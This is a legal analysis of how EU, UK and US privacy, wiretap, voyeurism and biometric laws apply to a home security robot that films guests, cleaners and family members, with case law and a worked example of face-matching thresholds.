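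Under *Lindqvist*, the household exemption does not cover posting a clip on a public page. Sending the clip to a few relatives probably is exempt, since Recital 18 includes social networking and the EDPB treats a tourist who shows holiday videos to friends and family as exempt. The difficult cases are in between, such as a neighbourhood group that anyone on the street can join. Ireland's Data Protection Commission says in *What is the household exemption?* that the exemption lasts only as long as the owner does not make the data public. A group that admits strangers seems public enough to fail this test. The EDPB treats disclosure as a separate act that needs its own legal basis, so posting one clip would not necessarily end the exemption for the owner's other recordings.

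In the invented household, data protection law is most likely to protect the cleaner, at least in the UK. Under the ICO's internal guidance, householders who use cameras to monitor employees or paid workers, routinely or on an ongoing basis, must comply with the UK GDPR even if the camera never films beyond the home. Filming a babysitter, or a plumber on a quick visit, is more likely to be a household activity. The ICO (2024) confirmed this general position in reply to a freedom of information request. It also released a 2019 draft that treated housekeepers, care workers and contractors who stay for several weeks as protected, but the ICO warned that its views might have changed.

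The exemption probably does not cover the robot's recordings of the cleaner, even if the owner bought it only to look for intruders. The robot films the cleaner every Tuesday, logs the time and room, and keeps the video for six months, so the owner could use the record to check the cleaner's hours. However, the ICO wrote its guidance for its own staff, and a court could disagree.

Short-term letting is commercial, so an owner who films paying guests in the spare room is not exempt from data protection law. If the room is let through Airbnb, the owner would also break the company's ban on indoor cameras.

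### Legitimate interests instead of consent

An owner who is not covered by the household exemption is a controller and needs a legal basis for filming. Consent is one possible basis, but the ICO advises that home cameras rarely need it, and the EDPB accepts it for systematic video monitoring only in exceptional cases. Everyone who enters the monitored area would have to agree beforehand, the controller would have to be able to prove it, and anyone could withdraw consent at any time. Walking past a warning sign does not count as consent. Employers should not normally rely on consent because employees may not feel free to refuse, so a form that a cleaner signs on the first day would give the owner little protection.

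The usual legal basis is legitimate interests, which lets a controller process data without consent if its reasons outweigh the effect on the people concerned. The EDPB's *Video devices & data protection* (2026) sets out three questions, all of which the owner must be able to answer satisfactorily. The owner can apply them to a specific patrol, such as the one at ten o'clock on a Tuesday, when the cleaner is at work.

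The owner must first have a real and present interest. Protecting the house against burglary qualifies if there is some evidence of danger, such as recent break-ins nearby. The EDPB does not accept national crime statistics alone as evidence, and it considers "for your safety" too vague a purpose.

The filming must also be necessary for that interest. In *Fairhurst* the judge applied a test of reasonable rather than absolute necessity, under which a measure fails if a less intrusive one would achieve the aim. The EDPB suggests that controllers consider locks, better lighting and secure doors before cameras. It also suggests that filming outside working hours is usually enough to protect business premises. The equivalent for a house is a robot that patrols when nobody is in. A routine patrol at ten on a Tuesday, when the owner knows the cleaner is in the house, does very little to detect intruders,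 so it probably fails the test. A patrol triggered by a door sensor is more likely to pass, because the owner cannot be sure that the cleaner opened the door.

The last question is whether the other person's interests outweigh the owner's. The EDPB asks what an objective observer would expect in the situation. It lists living areas, toilets and employees' workplaces among the places where people do not generally expect monitoring, and a sign at the entrance does not change what they can reasonably expect. Filming a paying guest in a bedroom would almost certainly fail this test, even if the owner announced it prominently. Comparing faces would make the owner's position harder, because stricter rules apply to biometric data.

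The cleaner has the same rights as anyone else a controller films. The most useful here are the rights to get a copy of the video, ask for its deletion and object to further filming. The owner normally has a month to respond. If other people appear in a clip, the owner may need to blur them before handing it over. After an objection, the owner must stop filming the cleaner unless there are compelling reasons to continue. The EDPB says that, without such reasons, filming on this basis is lawful only if the controller can switch the camera off immediately on request or gets people's approval before they enter. Someone who can dock the robot should therefore be in the house, or at least reachable, while the cleaner is there.

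These rights are hard to enforce. In most cases the ICO will not make a householder move a camera or delete recordings, and it does not take householders to court on a complainant's behalf. Complaints that need a closer look currently wait up to 40 weeks for a case officer. The invented household deletes video after 180 days, so if the cleaner complained on the day of the filming, the clip could be gone about 100 days before an officer took the case. The cleaner can instead go to court, as Fairhurst did, and seek compensation and an order to stop the filming. Fairhurst went through a two-day trial, though, and she was suing a neighbour rather than an employer.

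### Notice from a camera that moves

A controller must tell people about the filming, and the rules on this are written for a camera that covers a known area. The EDPB recommends giving notice in two layers. The first is a sign at about eye level that people can read before they enter the area. It lists the controller's identity, the purpose of the filming and people's rights, and shows where to find the full information. The second is an information sheet with the full details, on paper and perhaps also online. People must be able to work out which area the camera covers so that they can avoid it or change how they behave.

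In *Case C-422/24, Storstockholms Lokaltrafik* (2025), the CJEU ruled on a type of moving camera, the body cameras that Stockholm's public transport company had given its ticket inspectors. Pingen (2026), in *ECJ Clarifies GDPR Information Duties for Body Cameras in Public Transport*, explains that the cameras recorded sound and pictures throughout a shift and soon overwrote them unless the inspector chose to keep a recording. The Swedish regulator fined the company 16 million kronor, including 4 million for failing to inform passengers properly.

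The dispute was about whether Article 13 or Article 14 of the GDPR applied. Article 13 covers data that a controller collects directly from the person, and requires notice at the time of collection. Article 14 covers data from another source, and allows later notice and more exceptions. The company argued for Article 14. On 18 December 2025 the CJEU held that Article 13 applies, because an observed person is the direct source of the data even if they do nothing and don't know they are being observed. The Court was concerned that applying Article 14 could allow hidden surveillance.

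Under the ruling, a robot owner who is not exempt cannot argue that a moving camera makes notice too difficult. In *Ryneš* (2014), the CJEU had mentioned that controllers need not inform people if this was impossible or took disproportionate effort, relying on the part of the old directive that dealt with indirectly collected data. *Cameras just became a transparency problem*, a law firm analysis from eh.at, points out that Article 14's exceptions no longer matter if Article 13 applies.

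The robot's light and propeller noise cannot serve as this notice. The CJEU's press release (2025) lists what the controller must tell people, including its identity and contact details, the purposes and legal basis, who receives the data, how long it will keep the data, and the right to request access or deletion. The CJEU allows the two-layer approach, so the owner could put a short notice by the back door, where the cleaner comes in, and a full sheet in the kitchen. The short notice should list the rooms and times of the patrols, because the cleaner cannot work them out from the robot's position.

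The notice by the door should also mention the 180-day storage period. The EDPB says the first sign should include anything that might surprise people, including the storage period and any transfer to third parties. If the sign leaves these out, people may assume the camera shows live pictures and stores nothing. The owner would also have to justify the period, since the EDPB expects more justification the longer storage lasts, especially beyond 72 hours.

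### The maker's duties

The company that makes the robot cannot use the household exemption, because it is not a natural person and its business is commercial. Recital 18 confirms that the regulation applies to controllers and processors that provide the means for household processing. The owner can therefore be exempt for a clip of a friend while the company that stores the clip is not.

The company's duties depend on its role. A processor handles data on a controller's behalf and instructions. It must keep the data secure, but the controller has to answer the friend's request for a copy. Liu and colleagues found that Ring's terms for Europe describe the device's owner as the controller and Ring as only a processor. The researchers call owners "amateur controllers", who have legal duties but little idea how to meet them and little help from the company.

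The owner is probably exempt from the GDPR and so owes the weekend friend nothing under it. The maker can reply that it only follows the owner's instructions, so the friend should send any requests to the owner. If the exemption applies and the maker is right, neither of them has to respect the friend's rights over the clip.

Whether the maker is a controller or a processor depends on who actually decides why and how the data is used, whatever the company calls itself. If the maker uses clips to train its person-detection software or develop new products, it is a controller for that use because the purposes are its own. A friend who was recorded can then ask the maker directly for information, access and deletion. Storing a clip that only the owner can open looks much more like a processor's work. Cloud-based navigation is harder to classify. The owner wants the robot to find its way around,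 but the maker decided to send camera data to its servers and controls what happens to it there. One could reasonably argue that the owner and maker decide jointly, in which case the owner could be exempt and the maker still responsible.

### Criminal and civil law when the owner is exempt

The household exemption removes only data protection duties. Other laws still limit what an owner may film at home, and European human rights law sets a minimum level of protection. In *Söderman v Sweden* (2013), a man hid a camera in a bathroom to film his 14-year-old stepdaughter. The European Court of Human Rights held that Sweden had violated her right to respect for private life because Swedish law at the time gave her no effective criminal or civil remedy.

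Section 201a of Germany's Criminal Code punishes anyone who, without authority, takes or transmits a picture of a person in a dwelling and so violates that person's most intimate sphere of life. The maximum sentence is two years in prison. The dwelling need not belong to the person in the picture, so the section can protect guests. It would probably cover video of a guest undressing, but not of a cleaner mopping the kitchen. The offence requires intent, which in German law includes foreseeing a result and accepting it. An owner who schedules the robot to patrol an occupied spare room at bedtime, knowing what it is likely to film, may therefore be at risk of prosecution.

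France protects a wider range of situations but makes it easier to infer consent. Article 226-1 of the Penal Code makes it an offence to deliberately violate someone's private life by recording their image in a private place without consent. The penalty is up to a year in prison and a fine of €45,000, and it is higher if the offender is the victim's partner. But the law presumes consent if the person was recorded openly and with their knowledge, and could have objected but did not.

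In France, an owner is therefore better protected if the robot is noisy. The presumption probably applies if the friend hears the drone coming, sees its light and says nothing, but it does not apply if the friend is asleep. The cleaner's case depends on whether someone who fears losing work "could have" objected, which the article does not settle. The article also prohibits tracking a person's location without consent, and the presumption does not extend to that offence. It is unclear whether a log of who was in which room counts as location tracking, but an owner who uses one to follow a partner around the house should not assume that the partner's silence makes it lawful.

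The voyeurism offence in England and Wales is much narrower. Section 67 of the Sexual Offences Act 2003 covers recording a person in a private act, such as undressing or using the toilet, without consent and for sexual gratification. An owner who films the same scene for security does not commit it. The government's 2025 Crime and Policing Bill proposed a broader offence of intentionally taking an intimate picture without consent, with no requirement of a sexual purpose. Even under that wording, an owner could argue that the robot filmed the friend by accident during an automatic patrol.

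English civil law gives the friend a better claim, for misuse of private information. The courts developed it from *Campbell v MGN* (2004), in which the model Naomi Campbell sued a newspaper over reports of her treatment for drug addiction. A court asks whether the claimant had a reasonable expectation of privacy and, if so, whether the defendant's rights justify the interference. Neither question depends on the household exemption or on a sexual motive. A guest in a bedroom has a strong expectation of privacy, and the owner has little reason to check for intruders in a room where a friend is staying. The friend could seek damages and an order to delete the clip, but would have to find out about the recording and sue the host.

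## When does US law allow a robot to film or listen to people in a home?

In the United States, a guest recorded in someone's spare room has no general right to demand a copy of the recording or have it deleted. The guest has to show that the recording was a crime or a civil wrong, which depends heavily on whether the robot recorded sound. Federal and state wiretap laws protect conversations in a kitchen as well as phone calls. Varying state laws on voyeurism and private places govern silent video, and the person filmed may also have a civil claim for intrusion upon seclusion.

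### Conversations and the federal Wiretap Act

Despite its name, the Wiretap Act of 1968 (mainly 18 U.S.C. §§ 2510 and 2511) covers people talking face to face. Anyone who intentionally uses a device to intercept an "oral communication" commits a crime, and so does anyone who discloses or uses a recording that they have reason to know is illegal. To intercept means to acquire the contents of what people say, so an owner who listens live through the robot from work may be intercepting even if the robot stores nothing. The penalty is up to five years in prison and a fine of up to $250,000, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Privacy*, and the people on the recording can also sue.

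The Act protects speech only if the speaker shows an expectation that nobody is intercepting it and the circumstances justify that expectation. A quiet conversation in a kitchen normally qualifies. The Act does not cover silent video because such video captures no communication, as a legal study from the National Academies Press explains. A commentary by SANS, a cybersecurity training organisation, on Ring's 2020 drone raises the possibility that software could read lips in silent video, turning it into a recording of a conversation. The Act's definition of interception covers "aural or other acquisition", which gives that argument some support, but it would be hard to capture usable lip movements from a moving drone.

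Under the federal one-party consent rule in section 2511(2)(d) of the U.S. Code (2023), a private person may record a conversation if they are a party to it or if one of the parties has agreed beforehand. Most states have a similar rule.

In *Caro v. Weintraub* (Wesley, 2010), a federal appeals court held that a party to a conversation is someone who takes part, invited or not. A man had put his iPhone on a kitchen table and secretly recorded his relatives discussing his dying mother's will. The mother's husband sued, arguing that nobody had invited the son into the conversation. The court ruled that the son was a party because he had been at the table and had spoken up a few times.

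One-party consent does not protect someone who records in order to commit a crime or a civil wrong, such as blackmail. In the same case, the husband argued that this exception applied because the secret recording was itself an invasion of privacy. Judge Wesley rejected the argument because the exception applies only if the person recording intends some further wrong when they press "record". An owner who talks with a friend while the robot records them is therefore safe under federal law, unless the owner already plans to use the recording to harm the friend.

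### When the owner is out

Suppose that the robot in the invented household has a microphone. On Saturday afternoon the owner, the other adult and the child go out, and the friend's sister comes round. The two guests are talking in the kitchen when the robot begins its patrol and records them. Neither guest has agreed to this, and buying the robot and holding its account do not make the owner a party to the conversation. Unless the owner has another defence, the recording is unlawful even where only one party needs to consent.

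No US court appears to have applied this reasoning to a patrol robot. In the closest case, a Nebraska mother who was fighting her former husband for custody in 2008 sewed a recorder into their young daughter's favourite toy, a teddy bear, before his first unsupervised visit. For about five months it recorded whatever happened near the bear, including conversations involving the father's girlfriend, a neighbour, a cousin, the woman who supervised the visits and the office manager at a psychologist's practice. The bear once spent four or five days in the cousin's van without the child.

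In *Lewton Ex Rel. Lewton v. Divingnzzo*, the mother argued that she could consent to the recording on her daughter's behalf. Magistrate Judge Gossett did not need to decide whether a parent can do that, because the device had recorded many conversations in which the girl took no part. He ordered the mother and the grandfather, who had transcribed the recordings, each to pay $10,000 to each of the six plaintiffs.

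The robot raises the same legal problem as the mother's recorder in the toy bear, because the person who set the device running is elsewhere and cannot know who will be talking. The mother hid her recorder and wanted evidence against the father, whereas the robot is conspicuous and its owner is worried about burglars. But a good motive does not excuse an intentional interception. An accidental interception is lawful, and an owner could say that the robot recorded guests talking by accident. That is plausible the first time, but much less so after the owner has played back a few patrols, heard people talking and left the microphone on.

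A court may award actual losses plus the recorder's profits, or a fixed sum if that is greater. The fixed sum is $10,000 or $100 for each day of violation, whichever is more. If the robot unlawfully recorded the other adult every day for 180 days, the fixed sum would be $18,000, though a judge can decline to award it.

In a one-party state, the owner can get the other adult's agreement in advance, which would cover any conversation that adult joins but not one between two guests. Talking to the friend over the robot's two-way audio also helps, because the owner is then taking part in the conversation. That does not cover what the friend and the sister say to each other if the robot keeps recording after the owner stops listening.

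State law can be stricter than the federal Act, and the owner has to comply with both. Section 632 of California's Penal Code makes it a crime to record a confidential communication without the consent of everyone in it. In *Flanagan v. Flanagan* (2002), the California Supreme Court held that a conversation is confidential if a party reasonably expects that nobody is overhearing or recording it. The owner therefore needs a friend's consent to record such a conversation, even when the owner is in the room.

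The table assumes a private conversation and a robot that records sound.

| Who is talking | One-party rule | All-party rule |
|---|---|---|
| The owner and the friend | Lawful, because the owner is a party | The friend must also agree |
| The other adult, who has agreed to recording, and the friend | Lawful | The friend must also agree |
| The friend and the sister, neither of whom has agreed | Unlawful | Unlawful |
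| The cleaner and the child, with no agreement from the cleaner | Depends on whether a parent can agree for the child | Unlawful |
| The owner, through the robot's speaker, and the friend | Lawful for that exchange | The friend must also agree |

### Defences for an absent owner

The owner's best defence is that the guests knew about the recording and talked anyway. Courts accept implied consent but look closely at what the person knew. In *Griggs-Ryan v. Smith* (1990), a landlady had repeatedly told a tenant that she recorded all incoming calls, and a federal appeals court held that he had consented by using her line. In *Deal v. Spears* (1992), shop owners who suspected that an employee was involved in a burglary recorded her calls. They had told her only that they might monitor the telephone, and another appeals court found no consent.

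A friend who is told on arrival only that "there's a robot" is closer to the employee, while one who is told that it records sound, and at what times, is closer to the tenant. In a one-party state, the friend's implied consent would also cover the sister, because only one participant has to consent. In California, the sister would also need to know.

The owner might also argue that nobody in a house with a robot can reasonably expect a private conversation. In *Bertha Huff v. Carol Spaw* (Boggs, 2015), the chairman of an airport board accidentally called an airport employee from the phone in his pocket. She listened for 91 minutes, first to his discussion with a colleague and later to him and his wife talking in their hotel room, and recorded the last few minutes. The court held that the chairman had exposed his own words by placing the call, even by mistake, and compared him to someone who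 accidentally leaves a webcam on. But it reversed the ruling against his wife, who had not made the call, and sent her claim back to the lower court.

That distinction helps guests. An owner who forgets to turn off the robot's microphone resembles the husband, who controlled the device. A visiting friend resembles the wife, and does not lose protection just because someone else in the house owns a machine that can transmit sound. But the wife did not know the line was open, and a friend who has been told exactly what the robot records has less reason to expect privacy.

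The strongest authority for owners comes from Pennsylvania, an all-party state. In *Commonwealth of Pennsylvania v. Beth Ann Mason* (Baer, 2021), a father suspected his children's nanny of hitting them and hid a camera with a microphone in their bedroom. It recorded shouting and what may have been blows. The nanny, charged with assault and endangering children, asked the court to exclude the sound, but the state's Supreme Court refused. She had offered no evidence that she expected not to be recorded, and the majority thought such an expectation would usually be unreasonable in a child's bedroom because parents so commonly use "nanny cams".

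The majority in effect treated a common practice as an accepted one, so guests could lose protection as more households buy patrol robots. Two justices dissented, one because she thought the nanny had a reasonable expectation of privacy in the room. The decision concerns childcare workers in a child's bedroom. It does not settle whether a cleaner talking on the phone in the kitchen is protected, and it settles even less about two guests.

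Finally, a parent may be able to give vicarious consent for a child, but only to the recording of the child's own conversations. In *Pollock v. Pollock* (1998), a federal appeals court allowed this if the parent has a good-faith and objectively reasonable belief that recording is necessary for the child's best interests. A parent who has seen unexplained bruises might meet that test, but one who simply runs the robot on a schedule probably would not. The teddy bear case shows that the defence covers little when a device records everyone around it.

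The owner of a robot without a microphone, such as Ring's home drone, does not need to work out who was a party to a conversation or which state's consent rule applies. If the robot has a microphone, the owner can avoid most of these questions by turning off audio recording where the maker allows it, as Amazon says Ring does on one of its doorbells. Recording without sound is slightly less certain to avoid the consent rule in California. An appeals court in *People v. Gibbons* (1989) treated sexual conduct on a secret videotape as a "communication" under section 632, although another appeals court refused to apply the section to silent pictures in *People v. Drennan* (2000).

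### Silent video in private places

Some states protect people from silent filming more broadly. In Georgia, for example, section 16-11-62 of the *2021 Georgia Code* (Georgia General Assembly, 2021) makes it a felony to film someone's activities in a private place, out of public view, without the consent of everyone observed. The law makes an exception for home security.

One exception allows an owner or occupier to film for security, crime prevention or crime detection in areas where people have no reasonable expectation of privacy. Another allows residents to film for the same purposes "within the curtilage" of their own home. Curtilage usually means the land and buildings immediately around a house. The most important question for a robot is whether the phrase also covers the rooms inside. Georgia's courts have come close to answering it.

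In *Rutter v. Rutter* (Blackwell, 2012), a wife used hidden video cameras in the marital home during a divorce, hoping to document any harm her husband did to their children. He asked the court to exclude the recordings. Georgia's Court of Appeals found it unclear whether the law's exception for crime detection covered the inside of the house. It applied the rule of lenity, under which a court reads an unclear criminal law in favour of the accused, and decided that the exception did. It also counted the wife's search for evidence as crime detection.

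The Supreme Court of Georgia, in its own *Rutter v. Rutter*, reversed the decision in 2013 for a different reason. The governor had signed two bills on the same section a week apart in 2000, and the court held that the second had removed the curtilage exception by implication, so it did not decide what the exception meant. The legislature restored the exception in *SB94* (Georgia General Assembly, 2015), but there is still no authoritative answer on whether it applies indoors.

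If the Court of Appeals was right, Georgia gives the owner of a patrol robot a lot of freedom. Unlike the other exception, the curtilage exception does not exclude places where people expect privacy, so read literally it could cover the friend's bedroom, though a court might well resist that result. The owner would still need one of the three purposes. The trial judge in *Rutter* thought that the wife's cameras did not serve security, because she usually watched the recordings long afterwards, and did not serve prevention, because a hidden camera deters nobody. A noisy robot that sends live alerts fits both purposes better, but a patrol that the owner schedules to check whether the cleaner is working fits none of the three.

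The exception also covers only pictures. A separate paragraph of the same section prohibits secretly recording a private conversation in a private place. Another prohibits giving other people video of someone's activities in a private place without the consent of everyone in the video. The curtilage exception lets a resident give a recording to police or prosecutors, but it has no provision for posting the friend's clip to a neighbourhood group.

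Voyeurism laws are more common than laws like Georgia's but much harder to apply to a security robot. Section 647(j)(3) of California's Penal Code covers secretly filming someone with a concealed camera in places such as bedrooms and bathrooms where they may be undressed. Living with the victim, or being their landlord or employer, is no defence. The person filming must intend to invade the victim's privacy and must want to view their body or underwear. An owner who schedules a loud drone to look for burglars does not have that purpose and has not concealed the camera.

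New York's offence of unlawful surveillance, in section 250.45 of its Penal Law, covers secretly filming someone in a bedroom or bathroom for no legitimate purpose. The law presumes the filming had no such purpose unless the person filming shows otherwise. But it exempts security systems with a conspicuous written notice and cameras whose presence is clearly and immediately obvious. Lawmakers wrote statutes like this with hidden cameras in mind, so they may not cover a robot that buzzes and lights up, even when it films someone in a bedroom or bathroom.

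### Intrusion upon seclusion

Intrusion upon seclusion, a civil claim that most states recognise, fills some of this gap. Wesley, quoting the widely used *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, explains that a claimant must show that someone intentionally intruded on their solitude or seclusion, or on their private affairs, in a way that would be highly offensive to a reasonable person. The claim covers pictures as well as sound. The intrusion itself is the wrong, so the friend need not prove that the owner published the clip.

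The friend may not need to prove that anyone watched the video. In *Hamberger v. Eastman* (1964), a landlord had hidden a listening device in the bedroom of a couple who rented from him. New Hampshire's Supreme Court let them sue without evidence that anyone had listened. This matters for robots because nobody will ever watch most of the video they store.

The requirement that an intrusion be highly offensive helps an owner who has limited the filming. In *Hernandez v. Hillsides* (2009), the director of a residential centre for abused children found that someone was viewing pornography at night on a computer in an office that two women shared during the day. He hid a camera there and ran it only after the women had gone home. It never recorded them. California's Supreme Court agreed that he had intruded on their reasonable expectation of privacy, but it rejected their claim because he had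 kept the filming narrow and was addressing a serious problem.

An owner who lets the robot fly only when the house is empty could make a similar argument, but it would be much harder to make for six scheduled patrols a day through an occupied house. The friend would still have to prove intent, and the owner might say the robot was meant to film the room and not the person in it. That defence is weak if the owner set a patrol point in the spare room knowing that someone was sleeping there.

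### From the living room to the bathroom

A guest in the living room has little protection against silent video, because people come and go there and the guest already expects the household to see them. A court would probably not find a short clip of someone watching television highly offensive. Sound is different, because two people alone in a living room can reasonably expect that nobody is listening.

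A guest bedroom is much more private. In *Minnesota v. Olson* (1990), the US Supreme Court held that an overnight guest has a reasonable expectation of privacy in a host's home. The case concerned a police search, which is governed by the Constitution and not by the rules for private owners, but courts often borrow constitutional ideas of reasonable expectation in wiretap cases. The Court observed that hosts usually respect their guests' privacy even though they keep control of the house. The friend reading in bed can rely on the same custom.

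A guest filmed undressing by a robot would have a stronger legal position than one filmed by a visible fixed camera. A guest who sees a camera on the bedroom shelf can cover it, complain or get changed elsewhere, and one who does none of these has partly accepted being filmed. With a robot, the guest looks round the room, finds no camera and undresses before the robot arrives. This is more like someone walking in than a camera that was there all along, and each patrol could be a separate intrusion. No US court appears to have ruled on that comparison.

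Whether the bedroom door is closed may also matter. Judge Boggs wrote that a person must show an expectation of privacy through outward behaviour, for instance by taking precautions. Shutting the door is the obvious precaution, so a friend who leaves it ajar has a less clear claim. But people also leave bedroom doors open to let in air or listen for a child, which is little evidence that they would accept six months of stored video.

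Nearly everyone would regard filming in a bathroom as highly offensive, and security is a poor reason for doing it while someone is using the room. A patrol point on the landing outside is a greater practical risk than one beside the shower. From the landing, the Drone Cam's wide-angle camera could film through an open bathroom door. Amazon describes "Privacy Zones" on a Ring doorbell that block out part of its view. On a robot, such a zone would have to follow the floor plan, because the bathroom door's position in the picture changes as the robot moves.

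### Spouses, tenants and nannies

Marriage does not give an owner a general right to record a spouse. The court in the teddy bear case followed appeals courts that had read the Wiretap Act as prohibiting all interception unless a specific exception applies. It also cited an appeals decision in which a spouse could not plead ignorance of the law. Silent video of a spouse in shared rooms is harder to challenge, as *Rutter* shows, especially when the person filming also lives there.

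A partner who uses the robot to follow someone around the house may face stalking charges instead. SANS describes a Minnesota man who put spyware on his wife's phone and a tracking device on her car. A court convicted him of stalking and sentenced him to 30 days in jail. A robot's owner could similarly track a partner through its log of who was in which room, but a conviction would depend on the owner's conduct as a whole and its effect on the partner.

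A tenant or lodger has a stronger claim than a guest, at least in the rented room. *Hamberger* shows that a court may take a landlord's surveillance of a bedroom seriously. In Georgia, an owner who lets a spare room also cannot be sure that the curtilage exception covers it. The exception applies to the residence of the person using the camera, and the lodger could argue that the rented room is not the owner's residence.

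Nannies and other care workers have the least protection while they work. Georgia's Supreme Court held that a rehabilitation centre employee had no expectation of privacy in a patient's room, according to Lexis Legal News' *Rehab Worker’s Privacy Not Violated By Surveillance Video, Georgia High Court Says*. In both that case and the Pennsylvania one, the room belonged to the vulnerable person the worker was there to look after. Workers have more protection in an au pair's own bedroom or a bathroom that a nanny uses during the day. Cleaners have somewhat more protection at work than care workers, because employers have less reason to watch someone who cleans a kitchen than someone who is alone with a two-year-old. But a court could still decide that cameras in shared rooms are now an ordinary part of domestic work.

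### Signs and spoken warnings

A notice can support implied consent and make an expectation of privacy less reasonable, but its wording has to match what the robot does. The sister would not learn from a sign reading "cameras in use" that the robot has a microphone or compares faces. Some states regulate face comparison separately. In *Kearney v. Salomon Smith Barney* (2006), the California Supreme Court explained that a business can lawfully record calls if it tells callers at the outset. The equivalent for a house is a clear statement at the front door, before anyone starts talking.

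SANS suggests that a drone could speak a warning to anyone who approaches it. This suits a visitor in the hall, who can turn round and leave. It is less useful when the drone approaches someone in the spare room, because the warning, like the noise of the propellers, may come too late. Someone who is asleep cannot consent by failing to object, and a warning in English is little help to a cleaner who does not understand it.

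Filming a guest in the shower is unreasonable even if the owner has posted a sign. For the bedroom, keeping the robot docked during the visit is safer for the owner than any warning. If the owner insists that the robot patrol, it should announce itself from the landing and wait long enough for the guest to shut the door.

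## Must a guest agree before the robot analyses their face?

A robot that tells residents from strangers by their faces has to measure every face it sees. Illinois, Texas, Washington and the European Union have special rules for this measurement, in addition to any rules about video. In most other US states, guests have to rely on general privacy and consumer law, and lawsuits against Amazon and Google are now testing how far that law applies.

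### How software decides that a face is unfamiliar

The software finds a face in the picture and computes a faceprint, which is a set of numbers. Developers train the software so that pictures of the same person produce similar faceprints and pictures of different people produce dissimilar ones. The software then compares the new faceprint with each one the owner has enrolled. If the closest match is within a set distance, the robot reports that person's name. Otherwise, it reports an unrecognised person.

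Real faceprints typically contain a hundred or more numbers, but two are enough to show the method. Suppose the owner's faceprint is (2, 8), the other adult's is (9, 3) and the child's is (5, 1). The owner has also enrolled the weekend friend, at (1, 3), to avoid alerts during the visit. The threshold is 3.

On Tuesday the cleaner's face gives the faceprint (6, 6). Its distance to the owner's faceprint is √((6 − 2)² + (6 − 8)²) = √20, or about 4.5. Its distances to the faceprints of the other adult, the child and the friend are about 4.2, 5.1 and 5.8. All four distances exceed 3, so the robot sends its alert about an unrecognised person in the kitchen.

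The robot needed the numbers describing the cleaner's face for each of those calculations, so it had to analyse the face before it could tell that the cleaner was a stranger. As rawveg points out in *The Stranger at Your Door*, a system that looks for the people an owner has tagged must extract a faceprint from everyone in view.

A robot cannot use someone's face to check whether they have agreed to face comparison, because that check is itself a face comparison. If one person in the house refuses, the owner has to turn the feature off while that person is there or give the robot another way to identify who has come in, such as a personal alarm code for the cleaner.

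However, the software could erase the numbers describing the cleaner's face within a second of the comparison and still send the alert. Much of the legal argument depends on whether it erases them.

### Missed intruders and misjudged guests

No threshold is right for everyone. The table adds an intruder to the example, along with new pictures of the owner and the friend.

| Person and faceprint | Nearest enrolled face | Distance | Result at threshold 2 | Result at threshold 3 |
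|---|---|---|---|---|
| The owner, in good light (3, 7) | The owner | 1.4 | Recognised | Recognised |
| The friend, half turned away (3, 5) | The friend | 2.8 | Unrecognised, wrongly | Recognised |
| An intruder who resembles the other adult (7, 4) | The other adult | 2.2 | Unrecognised | Taken for the other adult |
| The cleaner (6, 6) | The other adult | 4.2 | Unrecognised | Unrecognised |

The threshold would have to be at least 2.8 to accept the friend and below 2.2 to flag the intruder. An owner who fears burglary would choose the lower setting, which would also flag the friend, and each wrong alert may put a picture of the friend on the owner's phone.

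Enrolling every visitor as a courtesy also makes the robot a worse burglar alarm, because a stranger is more likely to match one of the enrolled faces. Suppose a stranger has a one in 1,000 chance of matching any one enrolled face, and that the comparisons are independent. The chance of matching at least one of *n* faces is then 1 − 0.999ⁿ, which is 0.4% for four faces and about 5% for 50, the most that Ring lets an owner name.

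When the US National Institute of Standards and Technology tested 189 face recognition algorithms in 2019, many produced ten to 100 times as many false matches for some ethnic groups as for others, and false matches were generally more common for women than for men. The software has improved a great deal since then, but those tests used mostly posed photographs, whereas a robot films people from above, in lamplight and half turned away. In a home, a false match means the robot mistakes a stranger for a resident. If a family belongs to a group with a high false-match rate, its robot is therefore more likely to let in a stranger from the same group.

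Person detection only decides whether part of a picture shows a human being. Unlike face comparison, it doesn't compare the picture with a particular person's face, so it needs no faceprint. Person detection is enough when the house is empty, because anyone the robot finds is unexpected. Face comparison becomes useful when people are at home, but it then also analyses the faces of people who are allowed to be there.

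Turning away from the camera may not prevent recognition. Google's *Learn about familiar face detection* explains that its Nest cameras also use signals such as body size and clothing colour when a face is not visible. Laws about face geometry cover those signals less clearly.

### Illinois, Texas and Washington

| Law | Required before the scan | Deletion | Who can sue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois, Biometric Information Privacy Act (2008) | Written notice of the purpose and storage period, and a written release | When the purpose is met or three years after the last contact, whichever is sooner | The person scanned |
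| Texas, Capture or Use of Biometric Identifier Act (2009) | Notice and consent, not necessarily in writing | Within a reasonable time, at most a year after the purpose ends | The attorney general |
| Washington, biometric identifiers law (2017) | Notice, consent or a way to prevent later commercial use | When no longer reasonably necessary | The attorney general |
| Washington, My Health My Data Act (2023) | Consent, unless the person scanned requested a service that needs the data | On request | The attorney general or the person scanned |

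The Illinois law, usually called BIPA, covers scans of face geometry but not photographs. It therefore does not cover the robot's video of the cleaner, but it probably covers a faceprint computed from that video. A company must publish its schedule for storing and destroying such data. The cleaner has to sign the release, though an electronic signature is enough.

Damages are $1,000 for each violation, or $5,000 if it was intentional or reckless, according to Techlicious' *Apple Faces $32.5 Billion Lawsuit*. The article also reports that Facebook paid $650 million in 2021 to settle a case about photo tagging. In *Cothron v. White Castle* (2023), the Illinois Supreme Court held that every scan was a separate violation. The legislature changed this in August 2024, so a company that repeatedly collects one person's faceprint by the same method now owes that person at most one award for collecting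 it. If a robot negligently scanned the cleaner once on each of 26 Tuesdays, the most the cleaner could claim for the collection fell from $26,000 to $1,000. A guest now has little financial reason to sue alone, but a class of several million people could still claim billions.

BIPA has no household exemption, and its definition of a "private entity" includes individuals. An Illinois owner who compared guests' faces could therefore be liable as well as the maker, although the owner might argue that the maker's servers collected the faceprints. BIPA is less strict on employers than European law, since it allows them to make signing the release a condition of the job. A cleaner whom the owner employs directly may therefore have no real choice.

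Even BIPA may not protect a stranger's faceprint if the software discards it immediately. In *Zellmer v. Meta* (2024), a man who had never used Facebook sued the company for analysing his face in photographs that his friends had uploaded. A federal appeals court accepted that BIPA can protect people who are not a company's customers. But he lost, because the numbers that Facebook computed from his face could not identify him, and Facebook had discarded them almost at once. A robot's maker could not easily rely on that decision if it stored an unnamed faceprint and used it to recognise the same person later. Courts have not settled what counts as identifying. Law360's *Meta Fails To Knock Out BIPA Voiceprint Privacy Claims* describes a case that a judge allowed to continue because the parties disputed whether Meta could identify an Illinois woman from its recordings of her voice.

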